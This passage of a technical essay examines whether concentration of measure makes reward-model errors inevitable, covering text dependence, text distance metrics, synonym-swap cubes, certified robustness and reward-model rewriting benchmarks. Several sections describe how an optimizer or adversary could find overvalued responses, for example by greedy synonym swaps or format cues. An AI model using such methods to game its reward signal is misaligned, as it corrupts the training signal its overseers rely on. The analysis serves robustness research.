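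A weaker kind of concentration might also be enough for a theorem about reward models. Chazottes and colleagues (2026) discuss the blowing-up property. Take any small ε and any set of sequences that is not exponentially rare. If a source has this property and the sequences are long enough, a sequence from it has a probability of at least 1 − ε of being in the set or reaching it when at most a share ε of its symbols change. An adversary who can change, say, 2% of the tokens could then move nearly every long text into an error region that holds 1% of the probability. The guarantee would be weaker than for independent tokens, because the number of changes would grow in proportion to n rather than √n. Some sources have the blowing-up property but not the stronger kind of concentration. The mixture of English and French has neither.

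### Dependence across thousands of characters

How quickly a token's influence fades is partly an empirical question. In 1951, Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and concluded that context beyond about 100 characters helped little. Meister and colleagues (2022) thought it reasonable to treat many language models as having a limited memory, citing a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks, an older design, used only about the last 200 words.

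Newer models use much more context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each position in a text, they recorded −log of the probability the model gave the actual next token, which is the length of the shortest code for that token. They averaged this length over many texts and plotted it against the amount of preceding context.

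The main data were web pages from C4, a public collection of more than 365 million documents. The comparison of the four models used 30,000 passages, most of them 4,096 tokens long. The code length kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, and it showed no sign of leveling off. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The code length declined similarly for Wikipedia articles but seemed to reach a plateau for poems.

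If each character depended only on a limited stretch of the text before it, the code length would stop falling once the context was longer than that stretch. Scheibner and colleagues conclude that characters nearly 10,000 places apart depend on each other directly. They also found that the share of tokens that can be predicted with near certainty grows as the context gets longer.

They looked for the same dependence without using a language model. The mutual information between two characters is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. In C4 it falls steeply over the first 5 to 10 characters and then very slowly, in proportion to d^(−0.12) for a distance of d characters. A tenfold increase in distance reduces it by about a quarter. The amounts are small but measurable, because the estimates use about a billion pairs of characters. In Wikipedia the mutual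 information was lower and seemed to drop more sharply beyond about 1,000 characters.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich report much larger values, between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at a distance of 512 bytes, but each of their samples had only 4,096 bytes. Scheibner and colleagues estimate the error in such measurements as roughly the square of the number of different symbols, divided by the number of pairs. For samples this short, the error could be as large as the reported values, so the C4 figures are better evidence.

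The bound of Kontorovich and Ramanan stays useful in long texts only if a token's influence at distance d falls faster than 1/√d. Otherwise, the row sums grow at least as fast as √n. When influence is weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to its square, so an exponent of 0.12 for mutual information suggests about 0.06 for influence. Row sums would then grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. The comparison is rough because mutual information is an average over all texts, while the bound concerns the worst case. Two distant characters may also be related because both depend on the topic, not because one affects the other.

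Scheibner and colleagues consider a model in which each text has a hidden topic that affects all its words, and the words are otherwise independent. The code length then falls as the reader becomes more certain of the topic. Such a language would be a mixture whose parts each have concentration, as a defender of the theorem would hope. But to match the data, the model would need less than half a bit of uncertainty per character once the topic is known. That leaves very little freedom in word choice, so grammar and the order of events must account for some of the dependence between words.

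### Responses to a single prompt

These studies concern human-written text from many sources. A reward model scores a policy's responses to a prompt, and an optimizer can change the response but not the prompt. The relevant distribution is therefore that of the policy's responses to a single prompt.

Fixing the prompt removes much of the mixture, because a policy usually answers an English question in English and a request for a recipe with a recipe. The 2020 bound of Chazottes and colleagues holds for sequences that continue any fixed beginning, so it can apply to responses to a fixed prompt, but the influences must still add up to less than 1.

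The remaining responses may still fall into separate groups. If a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its center, half of a policy's responses might be for a ban and half against it. If a user asks for something risky, the policy might sometimes help and sometimes refuse. In both cases, the first few tokens determine much of what follows, as they do in the mixture of English and French.

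Each prompt also has its own base error. Suppose a reward model misjudges 1% of all responses, but all its errors occur on 5% of the prompts, where it misjudges 20% of responses. The base error is zero for the other 95% of prompts, so the theorem does not apply to them. An average error rate over many prompts is therefore not enough to apply the theorem.

For some prompts, the theorem might apply better than the figures for ordinary text suggest. Suppose a policy answers a routine request with the same 1,000-token letter every time, except at 50 positions where it chooses independently between synonyms. These responses are extremely predictable, but so is the product distribution with the same token frequencies at each position, because nearly every position always holds the same token. The two distributions are identical, so the bound needs no correction for dependence between tokens. If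 the reward model errs on 1% of the letters, 99% of the letters are within 22 token changes of one it gets wrong.

This depends on the tokens staying aligned by position. If the policy sometimes adds a word near the beginning, every later token moves by one position, which mixes the frequencies at each position. The penalty may then be high again, even though the shift is only a single insertion in edit distance.

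### Measuring α(b) for text

A literature search found no measurement of α(b) for any kind of text, only general theory and work on images. For images, estimates from samples suggest that concentration of measure explains little of actual classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples.

The method that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for images needs a large sample and a family of simple sets to search through. The sample is easy to get, because a policy can generate as many responses to a prompt as needed. Finding suitable sets is harder. Two responses of 1,000 tokens usually differ in most positions, so a small ball around each sampled response, which works for images, would contain almost none of the others. Researchers could instead define sets by a rule, such as all responses that recommend a ban on cars. They would then have to find the nearest plausible response inside the set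 for each response outside it.

As with images, a search of this kind can only show that α(b) is large, because it finds individual sets that are hard to reach. The theorem about errors applies only if α(b) is small. Showing that would require a proof that rules out every hard-to-reach set, probably starting from a measured limit on how strongly tokens depend on each other.

Alquier and Doukhan (2026) show in *Empirical concentration for chains with infinite memory* how to estimate such a limit from a single long sequence. They use the same sum of influences as Chazottes and colleagues (2020). For a small alphabet, they count how often each symbol follows each recent context, change one symbol of the context at a time, and record the largest effect on the next symbol. The estimate approaches the true value as the sequence grows, provided that the influences add up to less than 1 and fade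 fast enough with distance, and that every symbol always has at least some minimum probability.

The method is not practical for tokens. Under Alquier and Doukhan's suggested rule for choosing the context length, a sequence of a trillion symbols justifies looking back only 5 places. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ contexts of that length, and almost none of them would occur in the data. A language model could replace the counting, because it gives a probability for every next token in any context. But nobody could try every context to find the largest influence, and "San" and "Los" already show that the sum is close to 1 or above it.

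## What "nearby" can mean when texts are judged by meaning

The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues works with any metric, meaning a distance that is the same in both directions and is never longer than a detour through a third point. The theorem does not require nearby inputs to be similar in meaning, and the text distances with useful concentration results mostly do not measure differences in meaning.

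A useful distance between texts should put "The movie was good" far from "The movie was not good", which reverses the verdict, and close to "I enjoyed this film", which gives the same verdict without sharing a word.

### Changed tokens and edits

Hamming distance is a true metric on texts of equal length, and the theorem for independent tokens uses it. But it puts the negation close to the original and the paraphrase far away, which is the reverse of how their meanings compare. If we pad the shorter sentence with a blank, the negation differs from the original in two positions and the paraphrase in all four. The gap is wider in longer texts, where one "not" can reverse a page of advice, while a paraphrase of the page may change nearly every token.

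Edit distance does no better, since the negation is one edit away and the paraphrase is four. It is also a true metric. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, one text is within r edits of another exactly when the second is within r edits of the first. The proof of the general theorem needs this symmetry, and limiting the kinds of edit can break it. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) considers several limited adversaries, including one who can only insert words, and who can therefore turn "safe" into "not safe" but cannot reverse the change.

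La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that language researchers took their idea of robustness from work on images, where it means that the output stays the same for every input within a small distance of the original. A model can meet that standard for "the movie was good" and close variants such as "the film was nice", and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller".

Requiring a reward model's score to change little with each edit can also be harmful, because a single edit can greatly change the score a text deserves. Suppose a correct medical answer deserves a score of 5 and the same answer with "not" inserted deserves −5. If the model's score never moves by more than 1 per edit, it must be wrong by at least 4.5 on at least one of the two answers.

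### Allowed synonym swaps

Many researchers therefore allow the adversary only to swap words for synonyms. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) takes the synonyms from an embedding, a learned map from words to lists of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. A word's synonyms are its k nearest neighbors within a maximum distance, and the adversary may replace any number of words.

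Swapping words for synonyms cannot insert "not", so it correctly excludes the negated sentence. But "I" is not a synonym of "the", so swapping synonyms also excludes "I enjoyed this film", which should count as nearby.

The number of swaps is not automatically a metric. "Good" may be among the five nearest neighbors of "commendable" while a dozen other words lie closer to "good", so "good" can replace "commendable" but not the reverse. Making the lists mutual fixes this, but suppose they allow "slim" for "thin" and "thin" for "skinny", but not "slim" for "skinny". Then "skinny" can become "slim" in two swaps but not directly, which violates the triangle inequality. Counting the two words as two swaps apart restores the metric, but it also lets the meaning drift, since one more swap may lead to "scrawny". The count is a metric and preserves meaning only if words fall into separate groups whose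 members are all interchangeable.

Actual synonym lists are far from this. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that "good" and "bad" often lie close together in embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) changes "thoughtful" to "polite" in a comment on an airline's response to delayed flights, as an example of a harmless swap. But an airline can be polite without being thoughtful, so a model may be right to change its output after this swap.

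*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gives direct evidence of the problem. The researchers automatically altered students' answers and asked a language model to grade them. Synonym swaps reduced the reliability of the grades more than any other alteration, including typos, while paraphrasing had almost no effect. In two cases the researchers examined, the model rejected an answer after a swap had changed its meaning or broken its grammar, so some of the "errors" in such experiments are correct judgments of a worse answer.

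### Distance between embeddings

Other models turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The straight-line distance between two texts' lists is a metric on the texts, except that two different texts can share a list and so be at distance zero. This exception doesn't affect the proof of the general theorem. Researchers more often use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the lists. One minus this similarity is not a metric, because a route through a third list can be shorter than the direct distance. For example, two lists at right angles are 1 apart, but each is only 0.29 from a list halfway between them.

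Embeddings handle paraphrases better than word counts do, because they can place "movie" near "film" and "good" near "enjoyed". They are less dependable when a small change in wording changes the meaning, as thresholds from two studies of reward models show. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) accepted some automatic rewrites as close enough to the original if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of prompts with different meanings at similarities between 0.75 and 0.9. One pair consists of a question about the primary colors in subtractive color models and the same question about additive ones. The thresholds do not contradict each other, because the studies used different embedding models and a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing which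 model produced it.

A theorem that used this distance would therefore describe two learned models, the reward model and the embedding. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured how far a text's word vectors could move before a classifier's output changed, and found that robustness generally fell as the embedding's dimension increased. No known result establishes concentration of measure for embeddings of real text, and a result for one embedding would not carry over to another.

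### Sameness of meaning

The remaining candidate distance ignores wording. It is 0 between two texts in the same paraphrase class, meaning that they say the same thing and deserve the same score, and 1 between any other two texts. This distance is symmetric, going through a third text never makes it shorter, and it treats both rewrites of the movie sentence correctly.

This distance has almost no concentration, however. Widening a set by any amount below 1 adds only the missing paraphrases of its members. If no single class of paraphrases is very common, some collection of whole classes holds about half the probability, and widening that collection by less than 1 adds nothing. The concentration function α(b) is therefore about one half for every b below 1. At b = 1 the widened set contains every text, so the theorem guarantees only that an error exists somewhere.

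The exception is a prompt for which most responses mean the same thing. Suppose 95% of responses to a question about the capital of France say "Paris", and the reward model misjudges 6% of all responses. At least 1% of responses must then both say "Paris" and be misjudged, so every response that says "Paris" has a misjudged paraphrase. This argument uses only subtraction, not geometry.

A graded distance, with small values for slight differences in meaning, might have more concentration, but nobody has a formula for such a distance. Researchers would have to ask people how much two texts differ or rely on a learned model, which would again mean using embeddings.

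| Distance | True metric? | Concentration result? | Does a small step keep the meaning? | Inserting "not" | Paraphrase with no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tokens | Yes, at equal length | Yes for independent tokens, doubtful for real text | No | Close | Far |
| Edit distance | Yes, if all edits are allowed | The same | No | Close | Far |
| Allowed synonym swaps | Only with mutual lists, and with chains of swaps counted | Yes, among versions of one text | Yes, if the lists are good | Out of reach | Out of reach |
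| Embedding distance | Almost, for straight-line distance; no for one minus cosine similarity | None known for real text | Not reliably | Often close | Often close |
| Sameness of meaning | Yes, except that different texts can be at distance 0 | No, unless one meaning dominates | Yes, by definition | Far | Distance 0 |

### Why a text generator cannot be smooth

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues assumes a smooth generator that turns random numbers into images. A language model turns random numbers into text, so the theorem might seem to apply.

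The bound guarantees nothing without a constant L that limits how far the text can move for a given change in the list of random numbers that produces it. No such constant exists, because text cannot change gradually. If we move slowly from one list to another that produces a different text, the output must jump somewhere along the way, since no text lies between two texts that differ in one token. The lists just before and just after the jump can be arbitrarily close, yet their texts differ by at least one token.

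The argument would still hold if the text changed only in small jumps. With many normally distributed random numbers, expanding any set that has half the probability by 2.33 standard deviations raises its probability to at least 99%. If a change of that size never altered more than m tokens, then at least 99% of texts would be within m token changes of any set of texts that has half the probability. But one early token can determine most of what follows, so a tiny change in the first random number may alter nearly every token, and m may be as large as the length of the text.

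One could instead let the generator produce word vectors, which can vary smoothly. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) observes that a mixture of several synonyms' vectors is unlikely to match any real word. A theorem about vectors might therefore prove that an error exists at a point that no text maps to. A reward model receives tokens, so nobody could exploit such an error by writing a response.

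### The synonym cube

The theorem carries over to changes that preserve a text's meaning in one case. Suppose a response has k places where either of two words would do, such as "begin" or "start", and every combination of choices gives the same meaning. The response then has 2ᵏ versions.

1. Write each version as a string of k zeros and ones, one for each choice. The versions are the corners of a k-dimensional cube, and swapping one word moves along an edge.
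2. Pick a version by tossing a fair coin for each word. The choices are independent by construction, however strongly the tokens of ordinary text depend on one another.
3. Let the error region be the versions that the reward model misjudges. The base error is their share of all 2ᵏ versions.
4. The result for random bits from Diochnos and colleagues now applies with k in place of n. If the base error is 1%, then 99% of the versions lie within about 2.34√k swaps of a misjudged one.

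All the versions deserve the same score, so the misjudged neighbor is an inconsistency. The cube also extends to more than two options per position. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which each position has its own set of interchangeable words and the number of versions is the product of the set sizes. Talagrand's bound covers this case, with 3.03√k in place of 2.34√k.

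The distances are not especially short. With 100 choices, the nearest misjudged version may be 24 swaps away, while two random versions differ in 50 places on average. With 20 choices, a misjudged version is guaranteed only within about 11 swaps, slightly more than the average of 10 between two random versions.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee bounds a distance that no longer matters. In work on images, a limit on distance ensures that the altered picture still shows the same thing. On the cube, a version with every word swapped means the same as the original, so an adversary has no reason to stop after 24 swaps. The adversary needs only one misjudged corner, at any distance, and such a corner exists whenever the base error is above zero.

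Suppose each of 100 choices moves the score up or down by 0.05, an average version gets the right score, and a version counts as misjudged if its score is at least 2 points too high. A misjudged version then needs the higher-scoring word in at least 70 places, which happens in about one version in 25,000. Someone who tested a thousand random versions would probably find none. But someone who tried each swap separately and kept the higher-scoring word would get a version that scores 5 points too high and is about 50 swaps from a typical one. The theorem correctly implies that misjudged versions begin about 20 swaps from a typical one, but there is no reason to prefer those to the version 50 swaps away.

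The number of swaps matters if the synonyms are imperfect. If each swap has a 1% chance of spoiling the meaning, 24 swaps leave it intact 79% of the time and 50 swaps only 61%. The theorem also requires the reward model's errors to depend on wording. A model that treats a false claim as true may overrate every version of a response that makes the claim, and it may misjudge no version of a response whose content it interprets correctly.

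### Certified robustness to swaps and edits

Researchers can sometimes prove that a classifier's output stays the same for every text within a certain distance of a given text. The proof is called a certificate, and the distance is called the certified radius. Almost all of this work concerns classifiers that sort texts by topic or sentiment.

Yang and colleagues used the most direct method and tried every combination of a few synonym swaps. They tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on IMDB film reviews with up to five synonyms per word. In a random sample of 200 texts, 87% of the reviews withstood any single swap, 74% any two and 62% any three. Certifying a review against three swaps took nearly two hours on average. Short texts did much worse. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, only 6% withstood every combination of four swaps.

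A search for word swaps that cause errors succeeded on 90% of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, changing an average of 4.5 words in texts of about 215. Random swaps rarely caused errors. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 random rewrites of each review, changing up to a quarter of the words, and for 91% of the reviews, more than 90% of the rewrites kept the right label. Concentration of measure on a synonym cube would also produce rare errors close to almost every text. But if 1% of versions were misjudged and a review had 100 swappable words, the theorem would allow the nearest error to be 24 swaps away. The search found errors much closer than that, so most of the weakness comes from the classifier, not the geometry.

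Randomized smoothing is a faster method. Huang and colleagues make many copies of a text, delete most of the words in each copy at random, classify the copies and take a vote. With 90% of words deleted, one edit can affect only the 10% of copies that keep the edited word, and r edits can affect at most 1 − 0.9^r of the copies. If the winning label leads by more than twice that share, no r edits can change the result. The table gives their results for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

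| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified radius, in edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

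For the email and LUN data, where the method deletes 90% of words, the largest radius it can certify is 6, because seven edits could affect 52% of the copies and overturn even a unanimous vote. The true radii may be larger. The certified radii need not conflict with the inevitability theorem. Even if the 385 words of a typical SatNews article were independent, the theorem would guarantee only that, at an error rate of 8%, 99% of articles are within 53 changed words of an error.

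A certificate for edits also covers edits that change the correct label. If a classifier is certified at radius 1 for "The movie was good", it must give the same label to "The movie was not good". Huang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to single words such as "not" may explain why smoothing reduced accuracy most on film reviews. In a long review, though, one "not" seldom changes the overall verdict.

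Other methods give results of a similar kind:

- Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, limit how much one changed character can affect a network's scores. Their certificates involve no random sampling, but they cover only 38.8% of AG-News texts at one edit and 13.9% at two.
- Wang and colleagues certified ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions, with average radii of 3.51 words for AG-News, 1.58 for short film reviews and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Their formula includes a factor for how well rewriting preserves the model's output, and the radii depend on its value.
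- Bouri and colleagues limit both the slope and the curvature of small networks. They reached a certified accuracy of 90.7% on the Yahoo data set, where the adversary may use only listed synonyms. They acknowledge that many certified defenses assume knowledge of the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

Training a model for certified robustness does not teach it what words mean. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose testing models with linguistic rules instead of distances. A rule such as negation generates new sentences, an idealized judge supplies the right labels, and a robust model should be about as accurate on these sentences as on ordinary ones. They trained small networks that classified about 90% of ordinary film reviews correctly. On sentences such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good", the simplest networks scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training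 for certified robustness left them at 39% or 42%, depending on the size of the region it protected, and raised the accuracy of another design only to about chance. BERT, without such training, scored 79%.

### Reward models under rewriting

A reward model can err by changing its score when only the wording of a text has changed, or by keeping the same score when the meaning has changed.

Wu and colleagues tested the first failure by applying 28 kinds of rewriting to pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better response. Some add quotation marks or spaces, some introduce typing errors, and one uses a language model to paraphrase the prompt and both responses. Rewriting can make a response slightly worse, so they compared rankings rather than scores. The better response should still rank higher when both are rewritten the same way.

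All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as little as 73%, which suggests that the reward models had partly learned to recognize the box.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model of their own with an extra penalty:

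(r(y) − s)² + 10 · (r(y) − r(ỹ))²

Here, s is the score in the training data, y is a response, ỹ is its paraphrase, and r is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the difference between the model's scores for y and ỹ. The table compares a model trained with this penalty to one trained without it.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy before rewriting, without → with penalty | Points lost, all rewrites | Points lost, paraphrases only |
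|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The penalty helped against many kinds of rewriting the model wasn't trained on. But it did little against paraphrases in two of the four parts, and it lowered accuracy on the original texts. In three parts, paraphrases did less damage than the other rewrites on average, even though a paraphrase can change most of the words and some of the other rewrites change none. The number of changed words is therefore a poor predictor of whether a rewrite will mislead a reward model.

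A loss of 5 points is a net figure, so it understates how many pairs change, because some go from wrong to right. The figures may also overstate the effect of paraphrasing, because Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, and a few may have changed the meaning.

A synonym cube leaves out restructured sentences, which are probably more troublesome than synonym swaps. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that judge a robot's actions against a written instruction. General-purpose vision-language models usually changed their judgments more often when the researchers restructured the instruction than when they replaced words. Models trained as reward models were much steadier. Some models were accurate on average but gave different verdicts on equivalent instructions, while others were consistent but wrong.

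Shen and colleagues had earlier tested the opposite failure, using similar prompts that need different answers, such as what "RAM" stands for and what "ROM" stands for. Their reward models, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa, scored the right answer above the other prompt's answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, got 82.8%.

In a second test, the response stayed the same and the prompt changed. The reward models gave the higher score to the matching prompt 49.4% of the time, while people chose it 81.7% of the time. Standard training compares responses to the same prompt and doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should relate, so this result is less damaging than it looks. Shen and colleagues raised the models' scores on the two tests to 57.3% and 54.1% by replacing training responses with synonym-swapped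 versions and averaging each score with those of similar training examples.

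## What counts as an error in a model that gives scores

The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies only if the base error is above zero. A reward model's base error depends on which kind of discrepancy we count as an error and how large it must be.

### Three error regions

Let r be the model's score for a response, s the true score and m a margin, such as 2 points. We can then define an error in three ways:

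- A response is misscored if its score is off by more than the margin in either direction: |r − s| > m.
- A response is overvalued if its score is too high by more than the margin: r − s > m.
- A pair of responses to the same prompt is misranked if r(A) > r(B) although s(A) < s(B).

The definitions with a margin have a problem, because preference training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A model that ranks every response perfectly could therefore count as off by 10 points on all responses to a prompt.

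One remedy is to subtract from r and s their respective averages over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. A response is then overvalued by 2 points if its score relative to the average is 2 points too high. The errors for each prompt now average zero, so scoring some responses too low raises the relative scores of all the others. If a model scores 1% of responses 10 points too low and is otherwise accurate, the remaining 99% come out 0.1 points too high, which is too small to count as an error with a margin of 2 points.

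Most tests of reward models use rankings, which need neither a margin nor a constant. Tamber and colleagues prefer to study attacks on text scoring rather than on open-ended generation, partly because a ranking error is easy to check. But the error region is then a set of misranked pairs, so the theorem has to treat two responses as one input. Suppose each response has 1,000 independent tokens and the model misranks 20% of pairs. Talagrand's bound then puts 99% of pairs within 112 token changes of a misranked pair. The changes may be in either response, and they may also change which response is better.

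You can't tell from a misranked pair alone which score is wrong. If B should score 3 points higher than A but scores lower, then either A's score is at least 1.5 points too high or B's is at least 1.5 points too low, and only a score that is too high helps an optimizer.

### Error rates on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the standard test of reward models. In most of its domains, each prompt comes with four responses, only one correct, and the model succeeds if it gives the correct one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table shows the failure rates of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average of all the models Malik and colleagues tested.

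| Domain | What the correct response does | Prompts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Stays on the question | 495 | 1.6% |
| Safety | Complies or refuses as it should | 450 | 3.3% |
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 475 | 15.4% |
| Mathematics | Gets the right answer | 183 | 22.4% |
| Precise instructions | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 160 | 33.7% |

A failure means at least one of the three wrong responses outscored the correct one. An error rate of 33.7% therefore means that between 11% and 34% of the pairs of correct and wrong responses were misranked.

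A sixth domain, Ties, uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A reward model could score "red" 3 points above "green" and both above "chair". It would misrank no pair, but a language model trained on its scores would learn to say "red" every time. By the definition with a margin, "red" is overvalued.

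Newer methods mostly make fewer errors on some kinds of prompts and more on others. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which scores responses against learned written criteria, did better than a Skywork model on precise instructions (81.9% against 64.1%) but worse on safety (72.4% against 96.7%). *BiArbiter* (November 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters, fails on 4% of the Focus prompts and 56% of the precise instructions.

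The error rate also depends heavily on which texts the test contains. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports results on RM-Bench, a test that sorts its pairs by difficulty. One older Skywork model is wrong on 11% of the easy pairs and 58% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A newer one, trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs, is wrong on 2.4% of the easy pairs and 6.5% of the hard ones.

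The base error in the theorem is the error rate on responses that a particular policy gives to a particular prompt, and none of these figures measures that. The responses in RewardBench 2 come mostly from 20 language models. In some domains the researchers instructed the models to make subtle mistakes, then selected sets with one correct response and three wrong ones. The results make a base error of zero very hard to believe, but we can't infer its size from them.

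### When people disagree about the right order

A program can check whether an answer contains the letter u, but for most responses the only standard is what people prefer, and people often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a widely used collection of human preferences. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 sampled prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that new labels from language models with human guidance matched the original human labels on 87% of clear-cut pairs and 77% of debatable ones.

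People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

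A reward model can disagree with human raters and still have no base error. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 75% of people prefer one, and the model always ranks that one higher. If researchers test the model against one random person's choice per pair, it will appear wrong 25% of the time. But if the correct order is the one most people prefer, the model's error region is empty.

Even the majority's ranking is only one possible standard. Suppose 60% of people find response A slightly better than response B, and 40% find B much better. A wins the vote, but B may do more good on average. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bradley-Terry training on pooled raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that favors the responses that win the most comparisons. A model trained this way would rank A higher, which matches the majority's preference but may be an error if the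 standard is average benefit. Wang and colleagues therefore have their model produce a distribution of possible scores for each response.

### Errors confined to uncertain labels

The earlier searches for hard-to-reach error regions in images could put the errors anywhere. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, examined what happens when the errors must fall where labels are doubtful. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

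1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (largest share who choose any other label)

An image's uncertainty is 0 if everyone chooses the assigned label, 1 if another label is equally popular and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. In a data set where many people had labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average uncertainty was below 0.1, but it was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust classifiers got wrong.

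They also proved that an unrestricted search for the error region that grows most slowly can select inputs that any sensible classifier would get right. If the data form two normally distributed clusters, one for each class, that region lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the border between the classes.

Zhang and Evans then searched only for regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. This lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to about 82%, for a base error of 8% and changes of up to 8/255 per number. The best classifier at the time reached 66%, and one has since reached 75%, so the restricted estimate is closer to what real classifiers achieve. As with the earlier estimates, a better search could only raise the limit.

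A similar study of reward models would start from much more uncertain labels. With only two possible orders for a pair, the formula gives an uncertainty of twice the share of people who reject the assigned order. If two random raters agree on 63% of pairs, the average uncertainty is at least 0.49, more than double that of the misclassified images. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public collections with several raters per pair, which would provide the necessary data. Using AI judges instead could be misleading, because language models in the *TaP* study agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. Such high agreement would make the labels look certain whether or not they were right.

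Reward models' errors may not fall mainly on uncertain pairs. The Skywork model fails most often on precise instructions, where a program determines the right answer, leaving nothing to dispute. A search restricted to uncertain pairs would miss many of its real errors.

### When each token has a small effect

If a score changes gradually, we can apply concentration of measure to the score itself, without defining an error region. Suppose that changing one token moves the score by at most c. For texts of n independent tokens, McDiarmid's inequality gives

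P( |r − average of r| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −2t² / (nc²) )

With n = 1,000 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 1% when t is about 5.15. So at least 99% of texts score within 5.2 points of the average, although scores could span 100 points. The highest scores require hundreds of tokens to be favorable at once, which almost never happens when the tokens are independent.

Five points is still a lot on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a lead of 5 means that a judge prefers the better response 99% of the time. But with c = 0.01, 99% of texts score within 0.52 points of the average. Any two of them differ by at most 1.03 points, so a judge would prefer the higher-scoring one at most 74% of the time. The model would then predict no strong preference for almost all pairs, even though its scores could in principle range over 10 points.

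So if a score separates many good answers from many bad ones by a large part of its range, it must hinge on a few tokens or rely on dependence between tokens. Either is enough:

- Suppose ten tokens carry the facts and can each move the score by 5 points, while the other 990 can each move it by 0.01. McDiarmid's inequality then uses the sum of the squared effects in place of nc². It guarantees only that 99% of texts lie within about 26 points of the average, in a range of 60, which rules out very little.
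- Suppose half of all answers are careful throughout and half are careless throughout, and each token adds 0.05 to the score of a careful answer and subtracts 0.05 from that of a careless one. The two groups then score 50 and −50. No token has much effect, but the tokens are far from independent.

The same reasoning applies to the true score. One wrong digit in a dose can make a medical answer worthless, and a careful expert's answer tends to be good throughout. A true score that people would accept therefore has at least one of these features, and probably both. A reward model needs the same features to match the true score, so having them is not a defect.

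If neither feature were present, concentration would make large errors rare. Suppose one token can move the reward model's score and the true score by at most 0.1 each, and so their difference by at most 0.2. If both scores are measured from their averages, the share of texts overvalued by at least m points is at most exp(−m²/20), which is 0.7% for 10 points and about two in a billion for 20. A text overvalued by 20 points would also be at least 100 token changes away from any text with the right score. These bounds no longer hold if a single "not" can reverse the score a response deserves.

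### Low scores give an optimizer nothing

An image classifier that can answer "don't know" is still open to the attack that Shafahi and colleagues describe, which pushes images into the "don't know" category. Zhang and Evans did find a small benefit when one robust classifier skipped the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels. Its accuracy under attack on the rest was 60.4%, up from 59.5%.

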